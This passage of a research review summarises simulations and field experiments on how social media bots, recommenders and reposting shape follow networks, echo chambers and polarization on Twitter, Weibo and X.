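The three replacement rules led to similar numbers of groups of like-minded agents. Even agents that picked new accounts at random ended up in separate groups, because they kept dropping the accounts they disagreed with. Sasahara and colleagues conclude that selective unfollowing produces the separation, however agents choose new accounts. The Weibo bots chose accounts carefully but never unfollowed anyone, so the model's results are no reason to expect that a rule like theirs would split a network by itself.

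The rule for choosing a replacement did affect the speed and shape of the result. The recommendation rule more than doubled the speed. The repost rule doubled the number of closed triangles compared with random choice, so the same message more often reached an agent by two routes. It also created the most pronounced hubs, because agents could see who had written a reposted message, and agents whose messages were widely reposted gained the most followers. Following by reposts may therefore favour hubs on any topic, but it can't explain why the entertainment networks on Weibo were more star-like than the sci-tech ones, since both groups of bots found accounts through reposts.

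Sasahara and colleagues compared the model with a real network of 18,470 accounts, built from retweets about US politics in the six weeks before the 2010 midterm elections. They took the repost probability from earlier research and searched for values of influence and tolerance that fitted the data. They stopped the simulation once it was as segregated as the real network, so the match in segregation isn't evidence for the model. The simulated network also had a similar share of closed triangles, which is more encouraging. Distances between opinions showed the same two peaks as in the real data, one for pairs within a group and one for pairs in different groups. But this version used random replacement and couldn't reproduce the real network's hubs, and a different model might fit just as well.

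### Reposting in a later version

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) describes a later version of the model, in which 500 agents also see ten recommended posts at each step. These come either from agents with similar opinions or from agents who share many contacts with the agent reading them.

When agents change their opinions slowly but replace links quickly, they tend to surround themselves with like-minded accounts before opinions across the network diverge. When the tendencies to change opinions and to replace links were about equally strong, recommendations based on opinion pushed the network towards forming like-minded groups first.

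Networks that sorted themselves first almost always reached consensus when there was no reposting, but a significant proportion split into lasting groups when there was. A network can count as both sorted and in consensus because Zhao and colleagues measure sorting by the share of follows between agents who roughly agree, which is also high when everybody agrees.

Reposts also raised the number of unfollows in these networks by 34%. An agent that agrees with an account can still see posts it disagrees with when that account reposts others. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lasting splits to reposts trapping clusters of slow-moving agents around local opinions before they can drift together.

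### When the platform suggests whom to follow

Most platforms suggest accounts to follow, usually based on shared interests, shared contacts or both. Such a recommender applies something like the bot's two tendencies, homophily and triadic closure, to every user.

*The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) simulated several recommenders on networks of 400 agents. The recommenders consistently strengthened echo chambers only if agents already tended to be linked to others who shared their opinion (homophily) and the network wasn't yet divided into separate communities. Most recommenders had little effect in a network that started with little homophily, and some mixed the communities in a network that was already divided.

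In these simulations, an agent that accepted a suggestion dropped one of its existing follows at random. In another version, agents were more likely to drop accounts they disagreed with. The measure of echo chambers was the correlation between an agent's opinion and the average opinion of the accounts it follows. In networks that started with strong homophily and little division, one recommender raised this correlation by only 0.02 or 0.08 under random unfollowing, depending on the model's rule for changing opinions. With opinion-based unfollowing, the increase was 0.42 or 0.76, and even networks that started with little homophily developed echo chambers. This agrees with Sasahara and colleagues' result, although the two models use different rules for changing opinions.

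Suggestions based on opinion and suggestions based on shared contacts have different effects. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, mixed the two with a single dial, *ρ*. The probability that an agent connects to a given candidate is

*P* = *ρH* + (1 − *ρ*)*S*

where *H* is the candidate's probability under a purely opinion-based recommender and *S* its probability under one based only on shared contacts. At *ρ* = 1 only opinion counts, and at *ρ* = 0 only contacts do. Two exponents, *β* for opinion and *η* for contacts, set how strongly each recommender favours similar candidates. Ignoring a small amount of noise in the model, a candidate at an opinion distance of 0.1 is five times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.5 if *β* = 1, and 25 times as likely if *β* = 2.

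Agents polarized once recommendations favored either similar opinions or shared contacts strongly enough. Favoring similar opinions polarized them at a lower strength, around *β* = 1, and left their opinions further apart. Relying heavily on shared contacts broke the network into more disconnected pieces. But when recommendations depended mainly on opinion, adding a weak preference for shared contacts kept the network in one piece and let moderate opinions survive. An agent's contacts don't all share its opinion, so recommending their contacts preserves some links between agents who disagree.

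That benefit probably depends on the dose. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026), agents that could reconnect only to friends of friends ended up more polarized, and in many more separate fragments, than agents that could connect to anyone who shared their opinion. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization* (2021) simulated agents that differed in how they reacted to people outside their group, and found that connecting agents whose contacts didn't overlap moderated opinions. *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization* (Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet, 2021) started from real Twitter networks and found that recommenders could either increase or reduce polarization, depending on the principle they used.

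So "similar accounts" is too vague a description to predict a recommender's effect. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarization, also concludes that the link between the two depends on conditions. It finds the most direct evidence for effects on what people see, and much weaker evidence for effects on their relationships.

### Twitter's own suggestions

The best field evidence comes from *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 20 Twitter bots created before the 2022 US midterm elections. Each bot began by following one Senate candidate, and none posted anything. Half then followed whatever accounts Twitter's "Who to Follow" box suggested. The others followed accounts that had been retweeted by accounts they already followed, much the same rule that the random bots on Weibo used.

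The researchers labelled an account left-leaning or right-leaning if at least 80% of its election-related retweets came from influential accounts on that side, and neutral otherwise. In the averages below, density and reciprocity exclude the bots' own links.

| Bots | Density | Reciprocity | Followings on the first candidate's side | E–I index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic start, Twitter's suggestions | 0.18 | 0.77 | 40.53% | 0.31 |
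| Democratic start, retweeted accounts | 0.07 | 0.61 | 51.23% | −0.02 |
| Republican start, Twitter's suggestions | 0.19 | 0.72 | 19.63% | 0.61 |
| Republican start, retweeted accounts | 0.13 | 0.61 | 78.91% | −0.58 |

Networks that grew through Twitter's suggestions were denser and more reciprocal than those that grew through retweets, but less one-sided. Many researchers would take density and reciprocity as signs of an echo chamber, yet on Weibo, too, the more reciprocal networks were less narrow. For comparison, real followers of the same candidates on Twitter had 46.69% of their followings on the Democratic side or 42.52% on the Republican side.

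In three of the four rows, the E–I index equals the share of followings without the first candidate's label minus the share with it, so neutral accounts seem to count as crossing the political divide. An index of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that Republican-start bots mostly followed Democrats, although two of the five ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. The accounts Twitter suggested were also far more popular than those found through retweets. Some of the difference may come from celebrities and other accounts that rarely post about politics, in which case the suggestions made the feeds less political as well as more balanced.

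On Weibo, entertainment bots that chose reposts at random soon drifted away from their topic. On Twitter, the retweet-following bots made a similar random choice, but those that started from a Republican account ended up following accounts that were 79% right-leaning. Political accounts on that side apparently retweeted one another so consistently that a bot needed no content filter to stay among them. The effect was much weaker for bots that started from a Democratic account. Each group had only five bots, and Twitter suspended one of the bots, so the exact percentages could easily have been different. Duskin and colleagues also point out that starting from a single account gives early random choices a lot of weight.

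### Homophily in real follow networks

Models of selective following assume that similar accounts tend to connect. Recent measurements support this for opinions, but there is less evidence that accounts connect over shared topics, which matter more for topic-following bots.

Duderstadt, Vendrov and colleagues (2026), in *The Community Archive*, analysed about 5.4 million posts from 244 X users who had donated their data. They sorted the posts into 598 topics, linked the pairs of users whose topics overlapped most, and compared the resulting network with the network of actual follows. The two networks had different structures, which the researchers took as evidence against topic homophily among these users.

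The test by Duderstadt and colleagues doesn't quite support that conclusion. They described the follow network as a well-connected core and a looser periphery, and found that the topic network could not have come from the same description. But even if the two networks have different overall shapes, users with similar topics might still be more likely than average to follow each other. A more direct test would compare how often pairs with high and low topic overlap follow each other. The 244 volunteers also aren't representative of X, as the researchers acknowledge.

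Other shared traits are clearly associated with following. *Who Leads in the Shadows?* (2025) found that Democratic members of the US Congress were more likely to be connected on Bluesky, a Twitter-like platform, if they sat in the same chamber or came from the same state. Many presumably knew each other offline, so the follows may reflect working relationships more than content preferences.

Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, compared opinion similarity in Twitter follow networks with that in Twitter and Reddit reply networks. They measured each user's average distance in opinion from the accounts that user followed or replied to, then repeated the measurement with random accounts drawn from an equally wide range of opinions. If opinion played no further part, the real accounts would be closer than the random ones for about half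 of users. They were closer for 55% to 58% of users in the Reddit reply networks, and generally for more than 60% in the Twitter follow networks.

Follows may therefore reflect agreement more than replies do, since people often reply to argue. But the follow data cover abortion, gun control and other especially divisive American issues, which could explain some of the gap. The data are also several years old, with topics that include the 2020 presidential election. They contain no mutual follows because of how the original dataset was built, so they can't show whether like-minded accounts on Twitter form one-way stars or reciprocal clusters.

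## How other accounts respond to a bot

When a bot follows a stranger, the stranger normally gets a notification and can ignore the bot, block it or follow it back. If they follow it back, the bot's posts can then reach them.

People are much more likely to follow back an account that shares their politics, and some evidence suggests that a shared interest helps too. A bot with a visible preference therefore tends to become connected to like-minded accounts. But a bot with no preference can also end up among like-minded accounts, as most of a group of 15 randomly behaving bots did on Twitter in 2019.

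### Shared politics

Measurements of existing follow networks can't show why similar people follow each other. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, avoided this problem by using bots that posed as people.

In one experiment, researchers created eight bot accounts that looked alike except for the party each one favoured and how strongly. They randomly assigned the bots to follow 842 Twitter users who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, American news channels on the right and left. Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot from their own party as one from the other party. The gap was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14% and 5%, so most users didn't follow back even a bot that shared their politics.

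Democrats and Republicans were about equally selective, and how strongly the bot identified with its party made no clear difference. The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 users over 14 days, but after two days Twitter stopped the bots from following anyone else. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 13.5 points), but random assignment still makes the comparison fair. The bigger limitation is that people who retweet partisan news channels probably care more about party than most users do.

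The bots also retweeted political posts that matched their party, so users may have wanted the posts, a connection with a fellow partisan, or both. *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media* (Mosleh, Martel and Rand, 2024) separated these motives by making some accounts look human and others openly automated. In January and February 2023, these accounts followed 3,013 users. Sharing a party with the user raised the follow-back rate by 17.9 percentage points for the human-looking accounts, but only 4.7 points for the openly automated ones.

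Bots that were open about being bots and bots that passed for people shared the same sort of news, and people in a pretest expected them to be about equally informative. If users had only wanted agreeable news, sharing a user's party should have increased follow-backs as much for the open bots as for the others. The contrast is less certain in relative terms, because people followed open bots back less often in general, which left less room for a gap between the parties. Still, an open bot probably attracts a less one-sided following than one that passes for a person.

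The 2023 experiment also included politically neutral accounts. Users were 8.1 points more likely to follow back an account that shared their party than a neutral one, and 9.9 points less likely to follow back an account from the opposing party, so they avoided the other side about as much as they sought out their own.

Some users went further and blocked the bot. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, ran two similar experiments with about 2,000 and 4,000 users. In the first, users were about 12 times as likely to block a bot from the other party as one from their own. The gap was 5.7 percentage points for blocking and 4.8 for follow-backs. In the second, users were about four times as likely to block a bot from the other party as a neutral one. A bot that shows its politics therefore loses part of its potential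 audience on the other side, at least until those users unblock it.

An existing connection with an account can affect people's responses more than shared partisanship does. In the experiments described in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, people were more likely to reply to an account's correction if they already had a connection with the account, while shared partisanship had no clear effect on replies.

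### Shared interests

A topic-following bot may have no party, so these results apply to it only by analogy. *Rooting for the same team* (Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna, 2023) reports a more comparable experiment, conducted on Twitter during Brazil's 2022 election. Its fictional accounts supported a football club, a presidential candidate or both, and followed 4,620 politically active users over 43 five-day rounds.

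When the accounts showed no political preference, a shared club raised the follow-back rate by 13.4 percentage points, from about 23% to 36%. When they showed no club, a shared candidate raised it by 20 points, from about 17% to 37%. Among accounts that showed both, a shared club added 8.5 points if the candidates matched and 4.3 points if they didn't. A shared club therefore still helped when the candidates differed, but less than when the accounts showed no political preference.

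Every account presented itself as a football fan, and the study compared supporters of the same club with supporters of different clubs, many of them rivals. A club is more like a side in an argument than a topic, so this isn't quite a test of shared topics. A general liking for football might have a much smaller effect than supporting the same club.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the construction and infiltration strategies of social bots in sina microblog*, ran 96 bots on Weibo and varied their topic of interest between technology, news and games. Half followed users who shared the bot's interest and half followed users at random. In 42 days the bots gained 5,546 followers, about 58 each, and Weibo suspended none of the bots. Over the first four weeks, the bots that followed users with shared interests gained more followers than those that followed users at random.

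Wang and colleagues also scored each follower's influence by its activity, its audience and the responses its posts received. The combined score of a bot's followers was about 9% lower for the bots that followed by interest, even though they had more followers. The researchers attribute this to other bots and abandoned accounts around a topic, some of which follow back anyone. The researchers had also given each bot four to eight of their other bots as initial followers. If the total of 5,546 followers includes these, they make up between 7% and 14% of it.

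A bot's follower count is also a poor indicator of whether other accounts repost its content. The 96 bots received 951 responses in six weeks, mostly likes and comments. Only 0.74% of the responses, or about seven, were reposts.

In a later one-week test with a handful of the bots, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing whom to follow. Following the followers of existing followers brought in almost twice as many new followers as following by interest or at random. The other two methods must therefore have had similar results, so the advantage of a shared interest may be small or unreliable.

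Wang and colleagues attribute this result to homophily, but triadic closure seems at least as good an explanation. *The invisible handshake* (Mosleh, Eckles and Rand, 2025) describes an experiment on X that isolated the effect of triadic closure. The researchers' bots gained a contact in common with each user they were about to follow. For some users, the researchers removed that contact before the bot followed them. One visible mutual contact raised the chance of a follow-back by 35%, for example from 10% to 13.5%. The near-doubling on Weibo is larger, perhaps because the contacts of people who follow unknown bots are unusually willing to follow strangers.

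### Bots that acted at random

The bots in these experiments had a preference that other users could see. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Wen Chen and three colleagues used bots without one. Their 15 "drifters" ran on Twitter from 10 July to 1 December 2019 and averaged 20 to 30 actions a day. A program chose each action by fixed probabilities: 35% likes, 25% follows, 15% new tweets, 10% retweets, 10% unfollows and 5% replies. It then picked the target largely at random. The program couldn't distinguish political posts from other posts, or liberals from conservatives.

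The drifter bots had the names and pictures of fictional robots, with nothing political in their profiles. They were designed to differ only in the first account they followed. Three bots started from each of five news sources. Each bot also followed five accounts that its source followed and five of the source's followers. By mid-November, the five groups looked very different.

| Group | First account | Average followers | Average followings |
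|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The Nation | 98 | 209 |
| Centre-left | The Washington Post | 82 | 197 |
| Centre | USA Today | 37 | 150 |
| Centre-right | The Wall Street Journal | 143 | 254 |
| Right | Breitbart News | 194 | 303 |

The Right drifters had about five times as many followers as the Centre drifters. Part of this gap may come from a limit in the program. To avoid looking like spam, a drifter could follow a new account only while it followed fewer accounts than its number of followers plus 113. In every group, the average number of accounts followed was within four of that limit. A drifter with more followers could therefore follow more accounts, some of which would follow it back and raise the limit again. A modest difference in how willing people were to follow back could have grown into a large gap in followers.

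In their main test, Chen and colleagues treated the daily changes in each bot's follower count as separate observations, almost 390 per group, and found very strong evidence that follower growth in both partisan groups differed from that in the Centre group. But these observations are not independent, because a week of fast growth for one bot affects several of them. When the researchers calculated a single growth rate for each bot, with three bots per group, the difference between Right and Centre remained fairly clear (p = 0.006), but the evidence was borderline for Left against Centre (p = 0.054) and Right against Left (p = 0.060).

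The right-wing drifters all started by following Breitbart. In a sample of active accounts, 61% of those on the right followed Breitbart, while only 14% of those in the centre followed USA Today. Across all 15 drifters, those whose first source was more popular on its own side tended to have more followers (r = 0.52). The right-wing drifters might therefore have had a smaller advantage in followers if they had started from a less popular right-wing source. Because each group had only one first source, the experiment can't separate the effect of the source's politics from that of its other qualities.

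### The company the drifters kept

For each drifter, Chen and colleagues also sampled 100 of the accounts that followed it or that it followed, and checked which of them were connected. The networks around Right drifters were denser than those around Centre (p = 0.001) and Left (p = 0.019) drifters. The Left networks were not clearly denser than the Centre ones. In most cases, the accounts around a drifter also shared links that matched the politics of its first source.

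According to Botometer, the accounts that partisan drifters followed were more bot-like than those that Centre drifters followed. Accounts followed by Right drifters scored slightly higher than those followed by Left drifters. In every group, the drifters' followers were more bot-like than the accounts the drifters followed, so a drifter's follower count overstates its human audience, as it does on Weibo.

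Almost 15% of the links in the Right drifters' feeds came from low-credibility sources, a larger share than in any other group. Chen and colleagues counted links to 570 sites that earlier studies had identified as publishing false or extremely biased material. They didn't count Breitbart, which appears in some lists of hyperpartisan sites, so the figure isn't simply a result of where these bots started.

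To track the drifters' political leanings over time, the researchers scored hashtags and links from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), with USA Today set to zero. The Right drifters stayed on the conservative side in what they saw and posted. The Left drifters moved towards the centre, saw more conservative content and began to share it.

The moderate groups were less predictable. One Centre-left drifter became connected to many conservative accounts and moved right, and one Centre-right drifter moved left after it happened to follow CNN. With only three drifters in a group, one such change shifts the average a lot. The drifters' overall tendency to keep the politics of their first source is believable, but I wouldn't rely on the exact path of any group. The data for the Right group are especially limited in the last two weeks because Twitter suspended two of its three drifters in mid-November.

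### Little sign of bias in the feed

Twitter could have caused these differences by showing the drifters more posts from one side. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing the politics of the posts in a drifter's feed with the politics of all recent posts from the accounts it followed. If those posts were balanced but the feed leaned left, Twitter would be the likely cause.

The comparison was made for each of the five groups, once with hashtags and once with links. In eight of the ten cases, the difference was small, at most 0.30 standard deviations. The two larger differences were a shift towards the centre for the Right drifters when measured by hashtags (0.56) and a shift to the left for the Centre drifters when measured by links (0.76). Both were smaller under the other measure (0.26 and 0.09), and for the Left drifters the two measures showed shifts in opposite directions. These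 results look more like noise than a consistent policy.

The researchers collected feeds through Twitter's API, which didn't provide the personalized ranking that people saw. So their test could detect whether Twitter withheld one side's posts, but not whether it pushed them far down the page. They also didn't test Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow.

### Like-minded company without a preference

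The drifters show that a bot can end up among like-minded accounts without any built-in preference. The accounts near its starting point and the people who follow it back can be enough. So a bot's one-sided feed and followers don't prove that its operator designed it to promote that side.

A preference can still have an effect. On Weibo, choosing by topic made a very large difference to the entertainment bots' feeds. The drifter experiment had no group that chose by politics, so it can't show how much more one-sided such a bot would have become.

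The drifters' random choice of accounts was also not fully neutral. Half of their follows went to accounts followed by those they already followed, and an account with several such links was more likely to be chosen. This pattern, called triadic closure, tends to keep a bot in the same part of the network even if its program doesn't use political information. A drifter could also never unfollow its first source.

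### Why random bots broadened on Weibo

On Weibo, Min and colleagues' random bots started among accounts devoted to one topic, but by the end most of the content they received was about other topics. This is the opposite of what happened on Twitter, and there are several possible reasons for the difference.

On Weibo, the researchers measured the share of all posts that matched the topic, while on Twitter, they averaged the political leanings of the hashtags and links they could score. A feed of 50 posts might have ten political posts that all lean right and 40 posts about sport and the weather. It would be broad by the Weibo measure, because only 20% of it is about politics, but it would lean heavily to the right by the Twitter measure. The drifters' feeds could therefore have broadened in topic without any change in their political score.

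Something like this probably happened to some extent. On average, each drifter posted about 835 tweets, which contained about 194 scorable hashtags and 258 scorable links. At most about 54% of the tweets therefore contained either, and fewer did if some contained both. The rest weren't necessarily about other topics, and some were random quotations that the program posted, but the drifters clearly weren't posting only about politics.

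The rules for following also differed. A random Weibo bot could follow the source of a repost whether or not the accounts it already followed also followed that source. A drifter preferred accounts with shared contacts, which kept it closer to the accounts it started with. But drifters also did things that should have led them further away, such as retweeting trending posts and dropping older followings, so the rules alone might not explain the whole difference.

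The starting accounts may also have mattered. Each drifter began with one source and ten accounts linked directly to it, while the Weibo bots' starting accounts came from a large pool. A Weibo bot might start with a singer's fan club and a film magazine that had few contacts in common, which would give it several ways to reach accounts outside the topic.

Other accounts could also respond more to the drifters than to the Weibo bots. People saw the drifters' likes, replies and retweets, and one in ten of the drifters' follows went to somebody who already followed them. The program limited how many accounts a drifter could follow based on how many followers it had. The Weibo bots were silent, and although people could follow them, this did not affect which account a bot chose next.

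Some silent Twitter bots in the 2022 midterm experiment had a Republican starting point and found accounts through retweets. They stayed mostly among right-leaning accounts, even when neutral accounts were counted. This suggests that a random bot can stay on one side without a drifter's complicated rule or other people's responses.

Politics is therefore the most likely main reason, at least on the American right, where political accounts seem to retweet mostly one another. Politics doesn't always have this effect, since the Left drifters moved to the centre. The platforms, countries and years also differ. A cleaner test would run the same random program on one platform from both political and entertainment accounts, and score every feed both ways.

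### Newer tests on X and TikTok

The drifter experiment took place three years before Twitter changed owners in 2022. The 2023 follow-back experiment suggests that users still preferred their own party after the change, but the feed has changed more. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 test accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Some followed left-leaning accounts, some right-leaning accounts, some a balanced selection, and some nobody.

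Ye and colleagues collected the personalized feed itself, which Chen and colleagues couldn't do in 2019. For test accounts that followed anyone, between 56% and 62% of the feed came from accounts they didn't follow. In this recommended part, left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw more of their own side and less of the other than balanced accounts did. Test accounts that followed nobody saw content that leaned right.

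These test accounts never liked anything or followed anyone new, so the study isn't a repeat of the drifter experiment. It still suggests that a drifter on X today could develop a one-sided feed faster, because the platform would show it like-minded posts before it had found the accounts that posted them. The people around the bot would then account for less of its feed.

Newer experiments on TikTok also focus on recommendations. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) found this skew using test accounts. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes accounts more like topic-following bots, since a language model predicts how each should react to a video on a given topic. Neither study tests follow-backs. Nobody seems to have run a drifter or follow-back experiment on Bluesky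 or Threads, although both still rely on one-way follows and would suit such an experiment.

Bots may also influence which other people users follow. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants chose whom to follow over three rounds, and some had a language-model bot among their options. Compared with a control group, those participants tended to follow other people whose views were closer to the bot's. The network was built for the experiment and offered few accounts to choose from, so the effect may be much weaker on a large platform.

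## How a bot's reposts reach people

Once a bot has followers, it can change what they see by reposting. The Weibo bots never reposted, and the researchers who ran the Twitter drifters didn't measure what changed in the feeds of the drifters' followers. Other researchers have counted bots in real cascades, the chains of reposts that start from a single post, but a count can't show what people would have seen without the bots. Simulations can show this because a researcher can run the same network with and without bots.

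A bot's repost reaches people directly when it appears in the feeds of the bot's followers, some of whom pass it on to their own followers. It can also reach people indirectly, because the platform's ranking algorithm uses the repost as a signal and may show the post, or similar ones, to people with no connection to the bot.

### One repost over three steps

On the direct route, reach depends on how many followers people have and how likely they are to repost. Suppose a bot has 100 followers, within the range of the drifters' group averages. Suppose also that everyone else has 200 and that one in 400 people who receive a post reposts it.

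- The bot's repost reaches 100 feeds and leads to 100/400 = 0.25 further reposts on average.
- Those reach 0.25 × 200 = 50 feeds and lead to 0.125 reposts.
- Those reach 0.125 × 200 = 25 feeds.

The three steps reach 100, 50 and 25 feeds, or 175 in total. Each step reaches half as many feeds as the one before because 200 followers times a 1/400 chance of reposting is 0.5. When this product is below 1, cascades die out, and here the average total cannot exceed 200 feeds. If one person in 100 reposts, the product is 2, and the three steps reach 100, 200 and 400 feeds, or 700 in total.

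Individual cascades vary a lot around these averages. At the lower rate, about 78% of the bot's reposts get no further than its own followers. The example also counts some people twice, since like-minded accounts often share followers, and doesn't account for the many people who never scroll far enough to see the post.

### How selecting a topic changes the mix

Suppose one of the bot's followers reads 50 posts a day, of which 10 (20%) are about films. The bot then starts reposting five film posts a day. The follower still reads only 50 posts, so the reposts replace five other posts, one of which, on average, would have been about films. The follower now sees 9 + 5 = 14 film posts a day, or 28%.

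A bot that reposted five random posts from a feed with the same mix would add one film post and four others, so the share of film posts would stay at 20%. Both bots are equally active, but only the one that selects by topic changes the mix. The change is smaller if the follower already follows the accounts the bot reposts, because many of those posts would have arrived anyway.

The effect weakens quickly with distance from the bot. Someone who follows one of the bot's followers, but not the bot, receives an average of 5 × 1/400 = 0.0125 of the bot's reposts a day, or one every 80 days. At the higher reposting rate, they receive one every 20 days. So a cascade can reach hundreds of feeds but noticeably narrow only those of the bot's own followers. The effect extends further in a close-knit community, where a person might follow ten of the bot's followers and receive ten times as many of its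 reposts.

Reposts also show readers new accounts to follow, which is how the Weibo bots found the accounts they followed. At an invented rate of one new follow per 1,000 appearances of a repost in a feed, this bot's five daily reposts to 100 followers would produce about 15 new follows a month. A new follow can matter more than the repost that led to it. If the new account posts about films four times a day, the follower gets almost as many film posts from it as from the bot, and the new account's posts continue after the operator shuts the bot down.

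### Feeds with room for 15 posts

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) simulated the direct route with bots that spread low-quality posts. The paper was first titled *Information Pollution by Social Bots*, and its latest version is *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024).

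The latest model gives each simulated person limited attention, in the form of a feed that holds only the 15 most recent posts. At each step, an agent either writes a new post or reposts one from its feed, with equal probability. The chance that it picks post *m* to repost is

*P*(*m*) = *a*ₘ*e*ₘ*r*ₘ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

where *a* is the post's appeal, *e* is the number of times the agent's followings have shared it, and *r* is its recency, which falls as the post ages. The sum runs over all the posts in the feed.

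An agent might see two posts of the same age. One has an appeal of 0.5, and one account the agent follows has shared it. The other has an appeal of only 0.2, but five accounts the agent follows have shared it. Their scores are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the agent is twice as likely to repost the less appealing one. A group of bots that repost one another can raise a post's score this way if the same person follows several of them.

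Quality stands for things like truth or originality. It is separate from appeal, and agents can't see it. In the latest version, most human posts have high quality regardless of their appeal, and every bot post has a quality of zero.

Truong and colleagues ran the model on a network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts, each following about 180 others on average. The accounts came from 2017 data and belonged to people who often shared news and had linked to a low-quality source at least once. The researchers added about 500 bots and tested three tactics. Infiltration is measured by the probability that a person follows a given bot. Flooding multiplies the exposure bot posts get. The third tactic raises the chance that a bot post has the maximum appeal of 1, which is about six times the average for a human post.

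| Tactic | Average quality compared with no bots | Implied share of posts from bots |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration of 10% | under 50% | over 50% |
| Flooding, 32 times the exposure | under 70% | over 30% |
| Maximum appeal | about 70% | about 30% |
| All three together | about 30% | about 70% |

The last column is calculated from the model's assumptions. Human posts have an average quality of about 0.9 regardless of their appeal, and bot posts have a quality of zero, so the relative quality of people's feeds roughly equals the fraction of posts in those feeds that humans wrote.

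An infiltration of 10% means that each bot has about 1,000 followers in a community of 10,006, and that each person follows about 50 bots. Bots then make up about 22% of the accounts a person follows. Their share of the feed should be higher, because people also repost what bots post. If *f* is the fraction of posts in human feeds that come from bots, directly or through reposts, then 22% of incoming posts come straight from bots. Half of the posts from the other 78% of accounts are reposts, and a fraction *f* of those reposts began with bots. So *f* = 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 × *f*, which gives about 36%. The simulated share was over 50%, probably because the bots' repeated sharing made their posts look popular.

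No field experiment described so far came close to this level of infiltration, so the model represents a small community full of bots better than a whole platform.

In these simulations, agents were exposed to a post about ten times as often as it was reposted, so repost counts were a poor measure of exposure. Researchers who rely on repost counts to study a real platform may miss most of the audience.

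### What changed between versions

Infiltration was the most damaging tactic in both versions, but the results on targeting changed. Lou and colleagues used artificial networks and found that bots followed mainly by popular accounts did slightly more damage than bots with random followers when infiltration was low, but less when it was above about 1%. In the latest version, targeting popular accounts, accounts that shared a lot of misinformation, or accounts that leaned to one political side was less harmful than random following. These differences appeared only at high infiltration, so they don't show which tactic is worse when a network has few bots.

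When bots targeted one political side, they did less damage on average because their low-quality posts circulated quickly within that side but stayed there. This average can be misleading about information polarization, since feeds on the targeted side may become very narrow while the average across the network looks healthier.

Lou and colleagues also measured the diversity of posts in circulation, which is closer to information polarization than quality is. Both diversity and quality dropped sharply once people followed about 1% or more of the bots. Changing how attractive the bots' posts were had little effect on diversity.

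In an earlier paper, the researchers used a model without bots to test whether information overload and short attention could explain why true and false news were about equally popular on Facebook. They later found an error in the analysis and retracted the paper. The model could produce equal popularity only when it included bots, so bots are a possible explanation for the Facebook pattern, though other causes could produce it too.

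Unlike the simulated bots, a topic-following bot reposts what other people have written, and those posts needn't be worse than average. The calculation of the bots' share still gives a rough idea of how much of a community's feed a group of film bots could fill with film posts. But the simulated people have no favourite topics and never follow or unfollow anyone, so the model leaves out the new follows that reposts can produce.

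### When people mostly repost

*Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno, 2025) combines limited feeds and reposting with changing opinions, which the limited-attention model leaves out. Its model has no bots, but it shows how the amount and style of reposting can affect whether a network polarizes.

Each agent and each post has an opinion value between −1 and +1. With probability *μ*, an active agent takes a new post with a random opinion value; otherwise, it takes the top post from its feed. It then decides whether to publish the post. Followers who receive the post shift their opinions towards or away from it, and are more likely to shift away the further their opinions are from the post's. They may also unfollow the agent if its opinion differs from theirs.

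In one experiment, 1,000 agents reached consensus when every post was new (*μ* = 1). With the same settings but only 10% new posts (*μ* = 0.1), they split into two dense groups with largely opposing opinions. Oliveira and colleagues attribute the split to content being less varied when agents mostly repost. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that reposting could turn consensus into a lasting split, although the two models work differently.

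However, this experiment used an odd recommendation setting. The chance that a follower receives a post is

*P* = cos²(π/2 × |*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ| + *φ*)

where *b*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the opinions of the two agents and *φ* controls the recommender. The researchers set *φ* to π/2. At that value, a follower never receives posts from an agent with exactly the same opinion, receives about 10% of posts from one whose opinion is 0.2 away, and receives all posts from one whose opinion is 1 away. Few real feeds hide posts from people who agree with the reader. The switch from consensus to polarization may not occur under a more ordinary recommender.

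The more useful experiment for understanding bots starts from a polarized network. Two communities of 500 agents hold opposite extreme opinions, only 1% of links connect them, and nobody can unfollow. The researchers compared two rules for what agents publish. Under "conflicting" posting, the chance of publishing a post is

*P* = cos²(π/2 × |*θ* − *b*|)

where *θ* is the post's opinion and *b* is the agent's. An agent at +1 publishes a post at 0.8 with a probability of about 90%, a neutral post at 0 never, and a post at −0.8 again about 90% of the time. In their 2024 preprint of the same title, Oliveira and colleagues explain that this represents both confirmation bias and reactions such as quote retweets, in which people share a post with their own comment. Under "aligned" posting, agents follow the same formula but never publish anything more than 1 away from their own opinion.

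At two of the three recommender settings, conflicting posting kept the two communities polarized, but aligned posting generally brought opinions together once at least 30% of posts were new. At the third setting, *φ* = π/2, posts hardly travelled within or between the communities, and polarization persisted under both posting rules.

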